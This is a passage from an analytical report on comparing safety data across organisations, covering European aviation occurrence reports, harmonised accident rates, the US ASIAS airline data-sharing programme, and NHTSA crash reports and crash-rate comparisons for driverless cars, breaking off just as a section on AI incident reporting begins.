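The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020) gives the repository's size as 1,125,264 reports at the end of 2014 and 2,548,578 in 2019. The Commission estimated from earlier trends and air traffic that reporting would have grown without the regulation, but by less. It also found that reports had become about 10% more complete. The increase does not mean that flying became more dangerous, and the Commission treats it as a success.

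EASA's own review gives a different figure for the end of 2014, 953,633 reports. There seems to be no published explanation for the gap of 171,631, but the most likely cause is that the counts were made at different times. EASA published its figure in 2015, whereas the Commission took its figure from a later extract that also covered 2019. If states sent in old reports after EASA finished counting, the later extract would include them under 2014 or earlier years.

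EASA's other figures suggest that something like this happened. Its 2013 review put the number of occurrences since 2009 at 80,000 to 95,000 a year, according to Aerossurance's *EASA Annual Safety Review 2013 Published*. A year later, EASA gave an average of 407 reports a day for 2012, or about 149,000 for the year. Late reports could also explain the higher figure, but so could a change from counting occurrences to counting reports, since several people may report the same event. The repository grew by a factor of 2.3 or 2.7 in five years, depending on which 2014 figure is right.

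The mix of mandatory and voluntary reports is also unclear. The regulation set up a mandatory system for types of occurrence on an official list and a voluntary system for everything else. According to a paper that the United Arab Emirates presented at an ICAO meeting, mandatory reports tend to cover a state's known high-risk categories, while voluntary ones tend to reveal underlying conditions that have not yet caused an event.

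The Commission says that most member states do not separate the two kinds of report in their databases, but it bases this on a workshop where 14 of the 39 participants said so. It could not work out how many reports of each kind the repository held, or how far organisations were meeting their legal duty to report.

EASA says its own database, which is separate from the repository, has more technical occurrences because the agency is responsible for aircraft airworthiness. Member states collect most reports about flight operations and air traffic control, so an analyst who used only EASA's database would overestimate how much of Europe's risk comes from faulty equipment.

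Accidents and serious incidents made up less than 2% of the reports that states added to the repository in 2013 and in 2014, according to EASA. Between 14% and 19% were occurrences with no effect on safety, and 4% to 5% had not been classified. Authorities need to rate the risk of each remaining event in the same way to find the dangerous ones.

The regulation therefore called for a common European risk classification scheme. The Commission developed it by the May 2017 deadline, and EASA, which considered a count of accidents and serious incidents a poor measure of risk, had expected to start using it that year, according to Runway Girl Network's *EASA safety report highlights worrying increase in serious incidents*. But the laws that define the scheme and explain how to apply it date from 2020 and 2021. The Commission delayed the first law to adopt both together, according to a Commission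 document on Parltrack, a site that follows European legislation. In the meantime, states used other methods. Luxembourg's authority, for instance, charted an average "ERC Risk Index" for each occurrence category in 2016. Europe therefore had a common taxonomy years before it had a common way to compare the risk of similar events in different countries.

Only aviation authorities, accident investigators, EASA and the Commission have direct access to the repository. Airlines and others have to request information. They made 86 requests between the regulation's entry into force and the end of 2019, and authorities refused six. At a Commission workshop, 23 of 25 industry representatives said it was unclear what happened to their reports after they submitted them. Airlines that want to compare themselves with their competitors rely mainly on voluntary programmes.

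### One accident rate for ICAO and IATA

ICAO and the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, used to publish accident rates that measured different things. IATA's headline figure for 2010 was the number of Western-built jets lost per million flights. It left out repairable aircraft and accidents that injured people without destroying the aircraft. ICAO followed Annex 13, which includes such events, but its rate covered only scheduled flights.

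By 2011, the two organisations were working on a joint figure through the Global Safety Information Exchange, an agreement to share safety data. BoltFlight's *Harmonised accident rate reporting*, an article on an aviation blog, describes the agreed rate as the number of accidents per million sectors, where a sector is one flight from take-off to landing. The rate covers accidents that meet the Annex 13 criteria in commercial aeroplanes over 5,700 kg, on scheduled and unscheduled flights, including ferry flights that move an aircraft without passengers.

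For the joint rate, IATA therefore had to count injuries and repairable damage and include aircraft other than Western-built jets. ICAO had to include unscheduled flights in both its accident count and its sector count, because adding only the accidents would have inflated the rate.

Measuring accidents per sector rather than per hour also affects how airlines compare. Suppose two airlines each fly a million hours and have one accident. One flies ten-hour routes and the other one-hour routes. Their accident rates per hour are identical. Per million sectors, the long-haul airline has 10 accidents and the short-haul airline has 1, because the short-haul airline made ten times as many flights. Both rates are correct, but a table that mixed hourly and sector rates would be meaningless.

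Organisations that share a definition can still disagree about whether it covers a particular event. In March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 deliberately flew it into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. According to the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, EASA counted the crash in its accident statistics, but some other organisations did not because it was deliberate. EASA had left the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 out of its worldwide count of fatal accidents for 2014 because it was a hostile act.

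In 2015, airlines from EASA's member states had one fatal accident involving a commercial aeroplane over 5,700 kg, the Germanwings crash, and 24 non-fatal accidents. Including the crash raises the total number of accidents by only 4%, from 24 to 25, but it raises fatal accidents from zero to one and deaths from zero to 150.

The joint team's notes acknowledge that some organisations do not consider deliberate acts to be accidents, but the team gives these acts a code, SEC, because their consequences are similar to those of accidents and investigators can learn from them. An analyst with the individual records can therefore calculate the accident rate with or without them, but someone comparing two published rates has to find out which events each publisher left out.

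## Competing airlines' flight data and crew reports

US airlines voluntarily pool data from their aircraft and reports from their crews. Under Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), an airline collects readings such as speed and height from recorders on routine flights and looks for flights that went outside normal limits. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), pilots and other staff report their own errors and other hazards, in most cases without fear of punishment. A report gives details of the flight and a short account of what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. A committee that includes an FAA inspector usually reviews the reports every month.

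In 2008, 20 US airlines were analysing flight recorder data and 61 had a crew reporting programme, according to AeroSafety World's *Preventive Fusion (Expanded Version)* (2008). Both programmes helped airlines fix their own problems, but until that year no airline had a robust way to compare itself with the rest of the industry.

In August 2006, a regional jet crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, when it took off from the wrong runway, an error that had not caused a fatal accident for 20 years. FAA staff then searched 5.4 million records and found 116 earlier wrong-runway events. Jay Pardee, who ran the FAA's safety analysis office, thought that probably no airline would have found more than one in its own database. However, most of the records were already in government databases that covered many airlines, and nobody had noticed the pattern until after the crash, when FAA staff knew what to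 look for and found it in ten days.

### How the airlines' data became comparable

In 2004, committees of airlines, unions and FAA officials asked NASA to build a shared archive. Airlines had been collecting both kinds of data for years, but with different software, and no standard file format existed for exchanging either kind. Chidester (2007), in *Voluntary Aviation Safety Information-Sharing Process*, describes the solution, a distributed archive in which each airline kept its data on a server in its own building. For recorder data, it worked like this:

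1. The airline's software checks the data from a flight and copies them to the archive server. The copy keeps only the month, the aircraft model, and the airports and runways, so it doesn't show which flight it was.
2. The server stores the data in a common file format, using a standard list of several hundred parameters. If an aircraft doesn't record a parameter, the server marks it as missing.
3. The server flags values outside limits that experts have set, deletes duplicate flights, and calculates some further parameters, such as the aircraft's energy.
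4. An analyst at a central server defines an event as a pattern in the parameters, and the central server sends the same query to every airline.
5. Each airline's server searches its own flights and returns statistics and a list of matching flights, without the airline's name. It also logs the query, so the airline can see what the analyst asked.
6. The central server combines the answers and sends the totals to each airline, which can compare them with its own results.

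This design let analysts choose event definitions after the airlines had collected the data. If one airline's software flags an approach as too fast at 15 knots above the target speed and another's at 20, their counts of fast approaches are not comparable. But the archive held the speeds themselves, so an analyst could pick one limit and apply it to every flight.

Analysts could also restrict a query to certain aircraft models, since a normal reading for one model may be abnormal for another. They could not make up for missing parameters, so a query that used a parameter recorded only by newer aircraft would describe only those aircraft.

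Crew reports needed a different approach because crews wrote them in words and each airline had its own form. A working group agreed on a master list of 82 main fields and 466 secondary ones, covering the circumstances, the type of event and the contributing factors. An airline could adopt the list or translate its own fields into it. By spring 2006, NASA's team had matched the list to six airline and vendor formats.

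If a captain and a first officer both reported an event, the airline's server matched their reports by date, aircraft and flight number and merged them. It could do this because it still had the identifying details, which analysts never saw. The drug side-effect databases have much more trouble with duplicates because they receive reports with such details already removed.

The archive also had rules to stop analysts from working out which airline a record came from. A query of crew reports needed data from at least three airlines, and analysts could ask about a departure airport or a destination but not the route between two airports. The system hid airports and aircraft types that only one member used.

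By the end of April 2006, five airlines had contributed data from more than 200,000 flights to the archive and were adding about 50,000 flights a month. Three airlines had supplied crew reports, which yielded about 4,500 records. The common formats came after the airlines had started collecting data but before they started pooling it, and most airlines did not have to change how they collected it.

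### From seven airlines to more than 220 operators

The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) grew out of this work, and seven airlines signed up in October 2007. MITRE, a non-profit that runs a research centre for the FAA, acts as the trusted third party, much as Lhasa did for the drug companies in eTOX. It signs an agreement with each airline on how to remove identifying details and what analysts may do with the data. Members agree to use the data only for safety and never to punish anyone.

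The FAA (2020) told Congress that airlines at first refused to join ASIAS unless their flight data stayed on their own servers. This slowed analysis, and the airlines agreed to a central system once they trusted the programme. ASIAS had fewer than one million flight records in 2007 and more than 31 million by March 2020, along with 500,000 reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others.

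More than 220 operators have signed agreements, according to the programme's history on the ASIAS website. Most of the growth since the early years has come from outside the airlines, because ASIAS opened to general aviation in 2013 and to helicopter operators in 2020. By September 2020, the programme included 41 airlines, which accounted for 99% of US airline operations by the FAA's estimate.

Since 2010, an airline has been able to compare its safety measures with an industry average that doesn't identify any other airline. For example, it can learn whether its crews get more terrain warnings than average.

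Even when airlines use identical definitions, comparing their overall warning rates can mislead. Suppose crews at every airline get 5 terrain warnings per 1,000 arrivals at mountain airports and 1 per 1,000 elsewhere. An airline that sends half its flights to mountain airports will have 3 warnings per 1,000 arrivals, while one that sends a tenth of them there will have 1.4, even though its crews are no better. Comparing rates airport by airport would show this, but under the original archive's rules an airline could not do so for an airport that no other member served.

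Removing identities also made it hard to connect different records of the same flight. In 2015 members agreed to let ASIAS link these records, so that an analyst could see a flight's recorder data, radar track and crew reports together. ASIAS encrypts the details that identify the flight and removes them before it combines the data. *Global Safety Information Management Exchange* (2024), a paper that the United States and Australia submitted to ICAO, recommends exchanging identified data where possible, because this allows the richest analysis, and removing identities later, for example on publication.

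### Can pilots agree on what caused an event?

Recorder data are measurements, but someone has to judge what caused the event in a crew report. Before the archive existed, airline analysts read each account and sorted the causes themselves, so one airline's results were hard to compare with another's. Krokos and Baker (2005), in *Development of a Taxonomy of Causal Contributors for Use with ASAP Reporting*, tried to create a shared list of causes, with funding from the FAA and help from pilots at American Eagle, a regional airline.

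Researchers collected about 300 causes from incident reports and textbooks and merged overlapping ones, which left 94. Then 27 pilots sorted the causes into groups of their own choosing, and the researchers looked for a statistical grouping that matched the pilots' choices. When they forced the software to produce seven groups, they could not make sense of the results. Another method gave nine sensible groups, which three senior pilots reduced to seven categories: policies or procedures, human error, human factors, organisational factors, hardware, weather or environment, and airspace or air traffic control. The three pilots also assigned every cause to a category, and the researchers treated these assignments as correct.

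In an online survey, more than 100 American Eagle pilots then tried to sort the causes into the seven categories. The list was down to 91 causes because a few had appeared twice.

| Share of pilots who chose the expected category | Number of causes |
|---|---|
| 75% or more | 22 |
| 51% to 74% | 34 |
| 50% or less | 35 |

The pilots did best when the name of a cause indicated its category. They consistently put "organizational culture" under organisational factors. But only 52% put "night visual approaches" under the expected category, weather or environment, and 28% put it under human factors. The survey defined the categories but not the causes, so some pilots may not have understood what a cause meant. Three experts from the airline's safety office settled the 35 failures by discussion.

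The researchers tested the list on real reports in June 2004. Six people at a meeting of the airline's reporting programme independently read 44 reports with identifying details removed. For each, they chose a main category and a specific cause within it, and a second category and cause if they thought the report supported one. The researchers and the airline then clarified some definitions, merged a few causes, and repeated the test in August with five people and 28 new reports.

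| Measure | June: 6 raters, 44 reports | August: 5 raters, 28 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on main category | 70% | 71% |
| Kappa for main category | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Agreement on specific main cause | 50% | 52% |
| Agreement on second category | 69% | 61% |
| Agreement on specific second cause | 36% | 31% |

The June kappa covers only the 36 reports for which all six raters chose a main category. The figures for second causes cover 15 reports in June and 17 in August, because the researchers left out reports for which fewer than 60% of raters named a second cause.

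The percentages make the raters' agreement look stronger than it was. Krokos and Baker counted the share of raters who made the most popular choice, so if four of the six chose the same category, agreement was 67%. But at most seven of the 15 possible pairs of raters would have agreed, or 47%. Kappa, which corrects for chance, indicates weaker agreement.

Most of the disagreement was over human error and human factors. In June, kappa was only 0.17 for human error and 0.09 for human factors, compared with 0.78 for hardware and 0.71 for airspace or air traffic control. In nine of the 44 reports, some raters named human error as the main cause and human factors as the second, while most of the others did the reverse. If one airline's analysts always made the first choice and another's always made the second, they would categorize about a fifth of their reports differently even if the events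 were the same.

Krokos and Baker traced the confusion to the categories. "Human error" mostly described what the pilot did wrong and "human factors" mostly described why, so both apply when a tired pilot descends late. They recommended dropping "human error" from the list of causes and asking crews in a separate question what had gone wrong.

They considered the August results an improvement, and the raters found the list slightly easier to use, but overall agreement on the main category barely changed. Kappa for human factors rose to 0.24, perhaps because several raters had taken part in June, while kappa for organisational factors fell from 0.43 to 0.17.

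The raters had not witnessed the events and sometimes had to guess at causes from a few sentences. Krokos and Baker therefore wanted the crew members who wrote the reports to choose the causes. This would remove some of the guesswork, but thousands of occasional coders might apply the list less consistently than a few regular ones.

Krokos and Baker also advised other airlines to keep the seven categories but check whether the specific causes suited them, since the list reflected American Eagle's culture. Airlines that followed this advice could compare their broad categories but not necessarily their specific causes.

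### Why 125 trained coders did better

Coders agreed much more in a study of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts the human causes of accidents into 19 categories across four tiers. Two tiers cover what the operator did wrong (unsafe acts) and the circumstances that contributed, such as fatigue (preconditions). The other two cover supervision and the organisation.

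In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai (2013) asked 125 safety professionals to classify 95 causes from real accident reports. The participants had just taken a two-day course, and there were five causes for each category, according to the published version of the same title (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016). The coders agreed on the tier 84.8% of the time (kappa 0.79) and on the category 68.7% of the time (kappa 0.67). Kappa was lowest for decision errors, at 0.46, and highest for the physical environment and for supervisors' failure to correct a known problem, both at 0.82.

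The two studies probably differ most in the task. Ergai gave the coders each cause as a ready-made statement, so they only had to classify it. Krokos and Baker's raters had to find the causes in a pilot's account, which nobody had investigated, and decide which one mattered most. Ergai also describes an earlier study in which 11 Australian air force controllers used a military version of HFACS on two full incident reports and agreed on the category only 39.9% of the time.

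However, coders may disagree on how to classify causes even when someone else has identified them. In another study that Ergai reviews, a researcher picked out the causes from 14 incident reports, and four controllers agreed on the category only 36.1% of the time. The controllers had taught themselves the scheme from a workbook, so the two-day course probably helped Ergai's coders.

The categories also mattered. HFACS puts the act and the circumstances behind it in separate tiers, and kappa was 0.82 for unsafe acts and 0.80 for preconditions. Krokos and Baker's raters could not make roughly the same distinction between human error and human factors.

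### More detail, less agreement

All of these studies found less agreement on detailed codes than on broad ones.

| Coders | Agreement on broader codes | Agreement on finer codes |
|---|---|---|
| Krokos and Baker's raters, June 2004 | 70% (7 categories) | 50% (91 causes) |
| Ergai's trained coders | 84.8% (4 tiers) | 68.7% (19 categories) |
| Four self-taught controllers | 64.8% (4 tiers) | 36.1% (19 categories) |
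| Eleven air force controllers | 39.9% (categories) | 19.8% (subcategories) |

The studies used different tasks and measures, so the percentages are more useful for comparing the two columns than for comparing the rows. Agreement is 16 to 29 percentage points lower for the finer codes than for the broader ones.

An airline could get more consistent data by using only broad categories, but it would learn less. An airline that knows only that human factors contributed to 40% of events can't tell whether to change its rosters or its training. Krokos and Baker considered HFACS for crew reports and rejected it as too coarse to identify specific problems or suggest remedies.

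Analysts can work around this by counting events by broad category and then reading the accounts in each category for details. The original archive made this possible because it gave analysts the pilots' accounts as well as the codes. The FAA also planned to use machine learning to sort reports into known event types. A single program would apply the same rules to every airline's reports, but it could not recover a cause the pilot had left out.

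### What the pooled data have shown

ASIAS began with terrain warnings, which alert a crew that the aircraft is too close to the ground. Recorder data had shown clusters of unexplained warnings at several mountain airports. Pilots who hear many needless warnings may react more slowly to a real one. When analysts combined the recorder data with radar tracks, they found some warnings followed sharp turns or steep descents that controllers had ordered. In 2009 CAST, the partnership that helped write the occurrence categories, adopted its first measures based on ASIAS data.

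Later work drew more heavily on the pool. The ASIAS history gives these examples:

- In 2014, CAST adopted measures against aircraft straying from their planned departure routes. These were its first measures based entirely on ASIAS data, without an earlier accident or incident.
- In 2021, ASIAS completed a study of irregularities in the radio signals that guide aircraft to the runway. It could do this only by linking different records of the same flights.
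- In 2022, its analysis led Denver's airport to adopt an angled approach to one runway, to reduce the risk of collision with aircraft landing on the parallel one.

These cases show that pooled data can reveal a hazard and help people choose a remedy, but not how many accidents ASIAS has prevented. CAST reported an 83% fall in the rate of fatal airline accidents in 2007, but ASIAS only started that year, so it can't have caused the fall.

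The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show a limit of the pool. In 2019, after the first crash, ASIAS looked for signs of a fault in the aircraft's stabiliser controls, and the programme's history mentions no earlier study. The two aircraft that crashed belonged to Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines, while ASIAS mainly covers flights in US airspace. Pooling everyone's flights, as Mwendwa argues for, would have required a wider group of airlines.

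### Who can use the results

Government auditors have repeatedly found problems with how the FAA uses the data. In 2009 they criticised the crew reporting programme itself because poor FAA guidance had allowed "inconsistent use and potential abuse", according to AINonline's *DOT IG* (2009). Inconsistent use would also make it harder to compare the number of reports between airlines.

Auditors reviewed ASIAS in 2013 and again in March 2021. They acknowledged its progress, but in 2021 they found that the FAA still lacked a robust way to prioritise requests for analysis. The FAA did not expect to finish adding risk-prediction tools until 2025. According to the ASIAS history, work on a modernised system began that year.

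The auditors also found that the FAA did not give its airline inspectors the national trends, which could have helped them oversee airlines. Inspectors also made little use of the non-confidential data, partly because they lacked guidance and partly because other FAA databases had similar information. The FAA agreed to address these points. Airlines take part on the understanding that nobody will use their data against them, and the FAA has to balance this against inspectors' needs.

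The FAA extended that protection on 28 October 2026, according to *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026). A new order generally exempts information that companies voluntarily share through the US Aviation Safety Team, a partnership that includes CAST, from Freedom of Information Act requests. ASIAS had joined forces with the partnership in 2024. The order does not cover information about possible crimes, deliberate falsification, reckless conduct or substance abuse.

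The protection may last indefinitely, although the FAA can publish totals and de-identified findings. Airlines have less to fear from sharing a bad result, but outside researchers cannot request the underlying records to check how ASIAS defined an event or calculated a benchmark.

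## Driverless-car crash reports in the United States

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has required companies that develop driving software to report crashes to it on the same form, under Standing General Order 2021-01. The order applies only to the companies it names. The first version named 108, including truck makers, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. Companies that report late, incompletely or untruthfully face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

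NHTSA set up the reports to find defects that might need a recall. Researchers have since tried to use them to compare crash rates, which is much harder.

### Which crashes a company has to report

The duty to report depends on how much of the driving the software does. Driver assistance at Level 2 of the industry's scale controls speed and steering, but a human must pay full attention. An automated driving system, at Levels 3 to 5, can do all the driving, at least in some places and conditions. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4, so nobody on board has to be ready to take over.

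NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as any physical impact with a road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car can be involved without touching anything, for instance if its sudden braking makes another driver hit a pole. Near misses do not count. The company has to report a qualifying crash if its software was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. The current thresholds and deadlines are:

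| What happened | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Tow truck removed a vehicle | No report | Within 5 days |
| Damage probably above $1,000 | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the company's car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
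| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the company's car | No report | No report |

These rules took effect on 16 June 2025. Before then, companies had one day to report crashes that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user. They also had to report every crash of an automated car, however minor. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the one-day deadline kept companies' staff on call at weekends, while the agency often took several days to follow up.

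Because of the new damage threshold, crash counts from before and after June 2025 are not directly comparable. Researchers examined 736 crashes involving automated cars between 2021 and 2024. The automated car was standing still in 429 of them, and 368 of those 429 were too minor for most people to report to the police. Many crashes this minor probably no longer have to be reported, so a firm's count can fall after June 2025 even if its cars drive exactly as before. Similarly, an airline's count of cabin safety events fell when medical emergencies got their own category.

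The form has fields for the vehicle, the month, the road, the car's movement before the crash, what it hit, airbags, the worst injury and who, if anyone, was operating the car. It ends with a written narrative. The 2025 version dropped the zip code, which researchers use to compare similar places, but NHTSA restored it that September, according to Waymo.

The order runs until April 2028. In 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office (OMB) to approve three more years of reporting under the amended rules. It estimates that this reporting will take companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. The Transportation Department's spring 2025 agenda included a proposal to write most of the order into permanent regulation, according to the law firm Sidley. NHTSA also plans a rule on assessing automated driving, for which it would identify metrics to track safety outcomes, according to the regulatory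 agenda OMB publishes.

### Why the reports cannot rank the firms

NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, and it cautions in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that its crash counts are not adjusted for either. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, counted 488 crashes for Waymo between 2021 and 2024, 141 for Cruise and 53 for Zoox. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, but the other companies publish little or none.

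The IIHS researchers found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a person might have reported to the police, but Cruise's crash rate depends heavily on the mileage assumed. At 32 million driverless miles, the rate would match Waymo's. At 10 million, it would match that of human drivers in the cities studied, and at 5 million it would be twice the human rate.

Until 2025, more than one company could also have to report the same crash. General Motors owned Cruise, and both firms reported each Cruise crash. Waymo and Transdev, the contractor that employs its test drivers, both reported crashes with a test driver on board. Companies also filed updates, so the IIHS researchers had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They complained that NHTSA's identifier matched reports only within one company. However, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that the identifier already linked 149 groups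 of Cruise and General Motors reports and 139 groups of Waymo and Transdev reports, and missed only five pairs. Now only one company normally has to report each crash, unless another has different information.

Firms also differ in how they learn of crashes. A robotaxi's sensors can detect a very light contact and alert its operator almost at once. Cars with driver assistance mostly belong to private owners, and some manufacturers learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them. NHTSA points out that a manufacturer with better data links to its cars may report more crashes for that reason alone.

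A company may know about a crash and still not report it fully. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and NHTSA later reached a consent order with Cruise for failing to report the crash fully. About 35% of Cruise's reported crashes were serious enough that a person might have called the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. The difference could mean that Cruise had worse crashes or that it reported fewer trivial ones.

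The narratives could help, but companies can ask NHTSA to withhold them as confidential, along with the software version and whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for. Nearly all the narratives that the IIHS researchers read had some text removed, and a few had all of it removed.

Even a complete narrative is the operator's own account. Jang had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the narratives and code each crash in the categories that NHTSA uses for police-reported crashes. In 26 crashes, the form's data on the points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model coded only seven of them that way. Jang also checked 112 crashes in which an airbag had deployed. The model had rated 20 of them as too minor to report to the police, and none of those 20 narratives mentioned the airbag.

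Companies also fill in the structured fields differently. When a car has no human driver on board, Waymo enters "None" as the type of operator, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Waymo also uses remote staff to help its cars. A search for "None" to find driverless crashes between 2021 and 2024 returns 455 from Waymo and one from all other companies combined. Including remote operators adds 120 more, but a human may have been steering some of those cars from a distance, because the form doesn't distinguish remote driving from remote advice.

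Tow-aways are an imperfect measure of crash severity because they partly reflect company policy. Operators often collect a car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Jang found 791 crashes after which only the automated car was towed and 159 after which the other vehicle was. When Jang counted any crash with a tow as serious, reversing crashes seemed to make up ten times as large a share of automated cars' crashes as of human drivers'. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes were left.

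### One fleet, four definitions of a crash

Waymo publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate its crash rate and compare it with that of human drivers. The IIHS study is the latest large attempt by researchers outside the company, although it uses Waymo's own mileage figures and Waymo lists IIHS among its research partners.

The researchers first removed incidents on private property, incidents in which the software was not driving, and events that were not crashes, such as a parking gate arm hitting a car. That left 736 crashes across all companies. They then read each narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors or a famous name. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79.

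The figures for human drivers come from police records in the urban areas around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and from federal estimates of the miles driven there. They exclude freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not then use. The comparison covers about 50 million driverless miles and 222 billion human ones between 2021 and 2024.

The result depends on what counts as a crash:

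| Definition of a Waymo crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's rate compared with humans' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported crash on a public road | 372 | 7.4 | 4.06 | 83% higher |
| A person would, or might, have reported it to the police | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| A person would have reported it to the police | 25 | 0.50 | 4.06 | 88% lower |
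| It meets the "would, or might" test and injured someone | 14 | 0.28 | 1.51 | 81% lower |

The human figures count police-reported crashes in the first three rows and only those with an injury or death in the last. The first row is misleading because it compares every collision Waymo had to report, including scrapes, with only police-reported human crashes. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers leave more than half of their crashes unreported. Doubling the human rate to allow for this gives 8.1 crashes per million miles, slightly above Waymo's 7.4, which still includes the scrapes.

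The 68% figure depends on a judgement that another coder might make differently. Jang's language model, using a written version of the same test, coded 26.8% of a similar set of crashes as yes or maybe, compared with 21.6% for the researchers. If Waymo's count rose in proportion, its rate would be about 1.6 per million miles, still 61% below the human rate.

Location makes little difference to the overall figure. Waymo did more than half of its driving in Phoenix, where the human rate was highest, but weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's miles in that city lowers the human average only from 4.06 to 3.84. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was slightly higher in Austin, where Waymo had only two qualifying crashes.

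Phoenix drivers had almost twice as many police-reported crashes per mile as San Francisco drivers, but nearly the same rate of injury crashes, 1.36 against 1.28 per million miles. Drivers had to report damage above $300 in Arizona and above $1,000 in California, which may partly explain the gap in police-reported crashes. Different reporting thresholds also complicate comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers.

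### Adjusting the human benchmark instead

The IIHS researchers reduced Waymo's crash count to match what people report. For injuries, Waymo instead counts every crash with an alleged injury and raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. It also weights the human data towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records also leave out untouched vehicles.

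By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its own figures are:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Only the injury benchmark includes a correction for unreported crashes. Airbag deployments are a useful check because nobody has to judge whether they were serious. A missing passenger can affect the number of injuries, and a company's towing policy can affect the number of tow-aways, but neither affects airbag deployments in the same way.

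Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes almost matches the 81% that IIHS found, although Waymo's human benchmark is about two and a half times as high as the IIHS one. Waymo's figure for its own crash rate is higher by a similar factor, because it includes injuries that the IIHS researchers discounted, such as a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene. The two reductions agree only because each compares a crash rate with a benchmark from the same method. Comparing Waymo's own rate with the IIHS benchmark would give a reduction of 56%, and comparing the IIHS rate for Waymo with Waymo's benchmark would give 93%.

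The benchmarks differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS benchmark is 1.28. Correcting for the missing 32% would raise the IIHS figure only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from location, since the IIHS area includes Oakland and other nearby places, while Waymo's benchmark gives most weight to the busiest parts of the city. Neither benchmark is a definitive crash rate for human drivers, so another robotaxi firm's result would be comparable with Waymo's only if both firms used the same benchmark method.

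Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles, since a collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi fleet's rate counts its own vehicles, so the comparable figure is 3.3. Using 1.9 instead would make the fleet look about 70% worse.

Empty cars complicate the injury figures because there are fewer people to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS comparison, 31 involved a car with nobody inside. Jang found that 28% of driverless crashes from all firms that met a severity threshold injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. The share was 44% among automated cars with passengers, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that its reduction in airbag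 deployments is just as large.

Insurance claims define cases differently, since they depend on someone seeking compensation. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, which found that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles.

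### What can be compared without mileage

Jang's comparison covers every firm that reports because it compares the kinds of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have, not the number. This resembles the reporting ratios for drug side effects, which also don't need exposure data. The share of crashes that involved no other road user was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on how Jang defined a reportable crash. In rear-end collisions, the driverless car was rarely the one behind.

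These results cannot be used to compare the firms' crash rates, and 79% of the driverless crashes were Waymo's. The model's coding was also imperfect. Its crash types matched the form's structured data 74% of the time, and its answer changed in 18% of test cases that added or removed details irrelevant to whether a crash was worth reporting. For single-vehicle crashes, the errors made the difference between driverless cars and human drivers look smaller than it was, so they do not explain that difference.

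A model can read thousands of narratives, which the IIHS researchers say people cannot keep doing as fleets grow, but they would prefer NHTSA to collect the information directly. They recommend that companies report mileage by month, location and whether a human was supervising, and that the form use the same injury scale and crash types as police records. They also want the form to distinguish remote driving from remote assistance and to describe damage in standard terms, such as a scratched bumper or broken glass, so that fewer judgements depend on the narrative.

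## AI incident reports

Developers of chatbots, coding agents and other AI systems have no common form for reporting incidents, unlike robotaxi operators in the United States, who report their crashes on a single one. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which coordinates policy among mostly wealthy countries, has published definitions and a recommended form. The European Union and several US states have written their own reporting rules, and the OECD and a non-profit group each maintain a public database of incidents.

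### The OECD's definitions and form

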